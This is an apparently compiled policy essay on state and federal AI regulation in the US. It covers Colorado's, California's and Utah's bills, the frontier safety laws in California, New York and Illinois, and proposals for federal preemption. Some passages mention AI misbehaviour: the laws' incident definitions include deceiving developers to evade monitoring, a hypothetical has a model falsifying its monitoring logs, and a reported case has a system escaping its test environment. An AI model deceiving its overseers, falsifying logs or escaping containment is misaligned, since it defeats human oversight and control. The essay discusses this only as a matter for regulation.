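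How much a state's rule affects other states depends on whom it binds. A rule about how Colorado employers use software to judge job applicants mostly affects people in Colorado, although an out-of-state vendor may have to supply documents. The effects of a rule about how a company builds a model are much harder to confine to one state. Since most of the 2025 laws with private mandates bind deployers, the spillover objection is weaker against them than against the laws that worry AI developers.

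Spillovers can also help people in other states. If one state makes a company publish a safety plan, anyone in the country can read it. When a state has no rule, harm from a product made there can also reach people elsewhere.

Gerken and Dawson's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* goes further and calls spillovers an essential part of democracy. One of its examples is a Vermont law requiring labels on genetically modified food sold in the state, even if the producer has no facilities there. This is a reasonable defense of state power, but it doesn't support the claim that a state can experiment without risk to others, because it accepts that others will live with the consequences.

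State officials in both parties want to keep their authority. Fiefia was one of 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June 2026 against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court. Bipartisan groups of attorneys general have also opposed blocking state laws. At the December panel, Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection is reasonable, because a freeze would also stop a state from fixing a law that had gone wrong. But officials usually defend their own powers, so this opposition is weak evidence that states use those powers to run experiments.

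Fiefia also leads a task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, at Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers. He has said they are "coming together" because of concern about a patchwork. Coordination should make the laws easier to follow, but it also leaves less to learn, because nobody can compare a bill with an alternative if every state passes the same one at the same time.

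### Colorado, California and Utah

Colorado's AI Act seemed to be a clear example of a state testing an AI law, but its original duties never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations and asked legislators to improve it. It required developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. They replaced it on May 14, 2026, before any ruling in xAI's lawsuit.

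Colorado's revision can be read as a state correcting its own mistake or as a surrender to federal pressure. Polis's doubts and the postponement both came before Trump's order, so the Task Force cannot have created the wish to change the law. The replacement came twenty days after the federal government went to court, but that timing does not show that the lawsuit caused it. The legislative session was ending and the old law was about to take effect, and either would have forced a decision. Most likely, the revision was coming anyway and the lawsuit made it harder to oppose.

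On either reading, Colorado learned from arguments about the law's wording and likely cost. Nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination in hiring or what companies would have spent to comply. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, about a year before Colorado's law was supposed to start. Thierer and Chilson's complaint about untested rules is fair here, although Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill.

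California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, supports them more strongly. It requires the makers of widely used generative AI systems to offer a free tool for detecting their output and to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio that their systems create. Legislators postponed this law as well, from January to August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for fixes to the law while legislators in other states were already copying it.

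The law's effects are also hard to keep within California, because an image made there can turn up anywhere. If other states copy the law, that should in principle reduce the patchwork of state rules, but the copies will no longer match if California repairs its law and the other states keep the old text. Each legislature then has to make the repair itself, and some will do it late or differently.

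Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, did not become law. It would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If a chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it, its developer would also have needed a child protection plan. Employees who reported problems would have gained a right to sue.

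On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable." KSL's news report *Rep. Kennedy* describes Utah as the first target of the administration's pressure on states. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent. Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it, while Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate.

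HB 286 complicates both sides' arguments. Much of it resembled California's law for frontier developers, which had been in force for only six weeks when the White House objected, so Utah had not waited to see its results. Yet a Republican in a conservative state had taken up an idea from California, the kind of borrowing that DellaVigna and Kim found had become less likely. The opposition fits their findings better, since a Republican White House was pressing a Republican legislative leader. No judge had to rule on the bill, and nobody learned whether its reporting duties would have revealed anything useful.

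After the defeat, Fiefia ran for the state senate with a pledge to tackle AI, according to AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026). He beat the Republican incumbent in June with 69.5 percent of the primary vote. His win does not necessarily show support for HB 286, since the party activists AP's reporter watched him meet also wanted to talk about water shortages, immigration and chemtrails.

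Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, although he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Utah legislators are also considering whether to require independent audits of AI companies, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Schruers replied at the panel that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. A trial in one state could help answer that question if the state collected and published the results.

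Utah already has something closer to a laboratory. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test new products under customized oversight while officials study what rules the state might need (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*). The trials are small, and officials watch them before writing general rules, as the laboratories argument requires. KSL reports that Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, wants Congress to adopt the same approach. The main weakness is that participation is voluntary, so the findings may not apply to companies that would rather avoid oversight.

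## Frontier AI risk without a federal statute

Three states have enacted safety duties much like the ones Fiefia proposed for Utah. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding duties until 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable, so if courts struck down all three laws, no federal statute would require frontier developers to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous failure. The Justice Department's known court filings concern other laws, but the Task Force could challenge these three at any time.

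### What the three laws require

The laws cover the same companies, and their thresholds are much the same as those in Fiefia's bill. The thresholds are 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and $500 million in yearly revenue for the "large" developers, which have heavier duties.

All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

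The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they check models for dangerous capabilities and what they do about the risks. The framework must also cover models used only internally and the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Developers must follow the framework they publish. That duty is probably the law's biggest change, since the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged. A company could quietly drop a voluntary framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

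Developers must also publish a report with each new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report and, normally every three months, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York adopted nearly the same text in *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits.

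| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Large developers publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus the redacted report of a yearly audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, to two agencies |
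| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Advocates pushed for one in California and New York without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. But the audit mainly checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

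It is also unclear which companies the laws cover. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These are outside estimates, but a company's legal duties depend on the computing power it actually used, which outsiders often can't check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people outside a company could verify that the company is covered.

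Anyone can read the frameworks companies publish under SB 53, but the most useful records, the incident reports and summaries of internal risks, are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly reports of anonymized, combined incident data in January 2027. Those reports may show how many incidents companies disclosed but not which companies had them.

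### One incident, four reports

The three laws count these events as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

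Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a company with $10 billion in revenue discover that a frontier model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. The falsification was not part of a test. Nobody is hurt, but the model could have used the false logs as cover to launch a major cyberattack.

By Thursday, the company must report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It has until March 16 to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. All four require much the same information, including the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The company can write one report within 72 hours and send it to all of them, so the different deadlines add little work.

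If the company told nobody, it could owe about $3 million, or 0.03 percent of its revenue, assuming each state found one first violation. It would probably worry more about a public lawsuit by an attorney general than about the fine.

If all three laws were void, no federal AI safety statute would require the company to report. A publicly traded company might have to tell shareholders about a serious enough event, and anyone the model later hurt could sue. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that sells its models there could therefore have to inform European regulators but no American ones.

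The state laws also have a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill pending in Congress, would drop the requirement of death or injury for both stolen weights and loss of control.

In July 2026, a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and accessed systems it was not supposed to. If nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer, SB 53 would not have required the developer to report the incident.

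### How far the states have converged

State bills on frontier AI used to differ much more. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislators first wrote the RAISE Act around the cost of training a model, then switched to California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests the change could help large developers comply in several states.

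Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard. A company can therefore build one compliance program for all three, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws but strengthens the complaint that a few states are making policy for the whole country.

CSIS sees the states as laboratories of democracy because legislators tried several approaches and the more moderate ones became law. But those experiments tested which bills could pass. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 about six months before California's first incident report was due, so Illinois legislators could not have known what the reporting rules in California's SB 53 had revealed. They borrowed a text that had survived industry opposition, which is politically useful to know but is little evidence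 that the rules improve safety.

The states also wrote their laws with a future federal standard in mind. Under the mechanism described in Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rule. A developer can then declare that it will comply with state law by meeting the federal standard, and a breach of that standard also violates state law.

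California and New York would accept federal rules only in place of their incident reporting requirements, and New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would also accept federal rules in place of its requirements for frameworks and audits. But it will recognize a federal standard only if it includes independent audits, so a federal rule on incident reporting alone would not be enough.

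Because federal guidance can qualify as a substitute for state reporting rules, the administration could reduce duplicate reporting without an act of Congress or a lawsuit. A federal agency could publish a 72-hour reporting standard and ask California and New York to accept it. State officials would still decide whether it was strict enough, which may be why this route appeals less to people who want states to stay out of AI regulation.

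### Federal power without a statute

The federal government can act forcefully against a frontier developer even though no statute gives developers regular safety duties. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. Under the order Trump signed in June, companies can choose to give the government early access to their models for review. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

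On June 12, the government issued an export-control directive barring anyone but US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1. The Institute for Law & AI objected that the government had used legal powers never designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this with legislation.

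The public also knows little about how the voluntary system works. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not disclose the system's details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The federal government can therefore take a model off the market within a day, which none of the three state laws allows a state to do. But the export order created no continuing duty to disclose. In June 2026, the company with the falsified logs could have kept them secret from the federal government unless a contract required it to disclose them.

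### Who should handle catastrophic risk

Safety groups argue that removing the state laws would remove the only binding public duties on frontier developers. The advocacy group Encode helped write those duties into law as a cosponsor of SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." That is a good test, and a moratorium without federal rules would fail it.

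Another argument for keeping the laws is that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, as Colorado did before its AI Act took effect, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends on whether the laws make a catastrophe less likely. If they lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, they would save an average of $1 million a year, not counting deaths. That might be less than several large companies spend on compliance. The argument is much stronger for disasters far above the laws' threshold, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

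Nobody has measured how publication and reporting requirements affect risk, and the effect is probably indirect. Publication lets outsiders spot weak safeguards, and reporting gives officials a chance to act before an incident gets worse. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care."

Supporters of federal control reply that catastrophic risk crosses state lines. An FAQ from Trahan's office argued that standards for transparency and audits "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level," Roll Call reported. Even Fiefia agrees. A state emergency office is unlikely to have the classified intelligence needed to judge whether a model really helps someone build a biological weapon.

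These are good reasons for Congress to pass a law, but they do not justify removing the state laws first. Even if a state office cannot fully assess the danger, it can receive an incident report and forward it to federal officials, as SB 53 permits. The usual spillover objection is also weaker here, because a California rule that prevents a catastrophe protects people in every state.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and the developer can publish the required report on release day. The federal export order, by contrast, kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. The remaining objection, that regulation slows American companies down and helps China, would carry more weight against a future state law with an approval requirement or a mandatory shutdown mechanism like SB 1047's.

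### A floor or a ceiling

The leading federal proposals come from Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, contained the three-year freeze on state laws about AI development but would have let states regulate how people use AI. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones, including public safety frameworks and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

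Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office compared the plan to the Clean Air Act in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). State attorneys general would help enforce a single standard, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure." State enforcement answers the fear that a hostile administration would ignore the law, but it does not help a state that thinks the standard is too weak. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

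Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It goes beyond the state laws in several ways, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Its middle tier includes frontier developers with as little as $50 million in revenue if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, which would cover heavily funded companies that the states' $500 million test excludes. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, a stricter test than Illinois's compliance audit.

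The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. These rules would give companies much of the due process that Anthropic lacked in June.

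In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt existing laws. Whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois have, would probably remain in force because they are not among the three subjects.

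A ceiling at this level would protect the public more than the state laws do now, but it could become outdated. The bill lets federal officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the federal rules, and states might not be free to cover them. Developers would also have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so if preemption began immediately, neither level of government might require one for months.

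On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the preemption clause to a floor. This would remove most of the danger that a federal law becomes outdated, but courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective. If Congress required companies to report every theft of model weights within ten days, New York's 72-hour deadline would be shorter, but its law covers a theft only if someone dies or is injured. Comparing the laws provision by provision would let New York keep its deadline for the incidents its law covers, and the federal rule would apply to the rest.

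Industry groups still want one national rule. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment." The governor signed it. Fragmentation is still modest for frontier developers because the three state laws are so similar, but a federal floor would not guarantee that they remain similar.

Alan Butler of EPIC objects to preemption by executive order, which is compatible with Congress setting either a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. A floor fits EPIC's position better, because the group criticized Colorado's replacement law for removing "many important safety and testing requirements," and a federal ceiling could stop a state from restoring them.

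Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That improves the prospects for a floor, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full text of the version with a floor.
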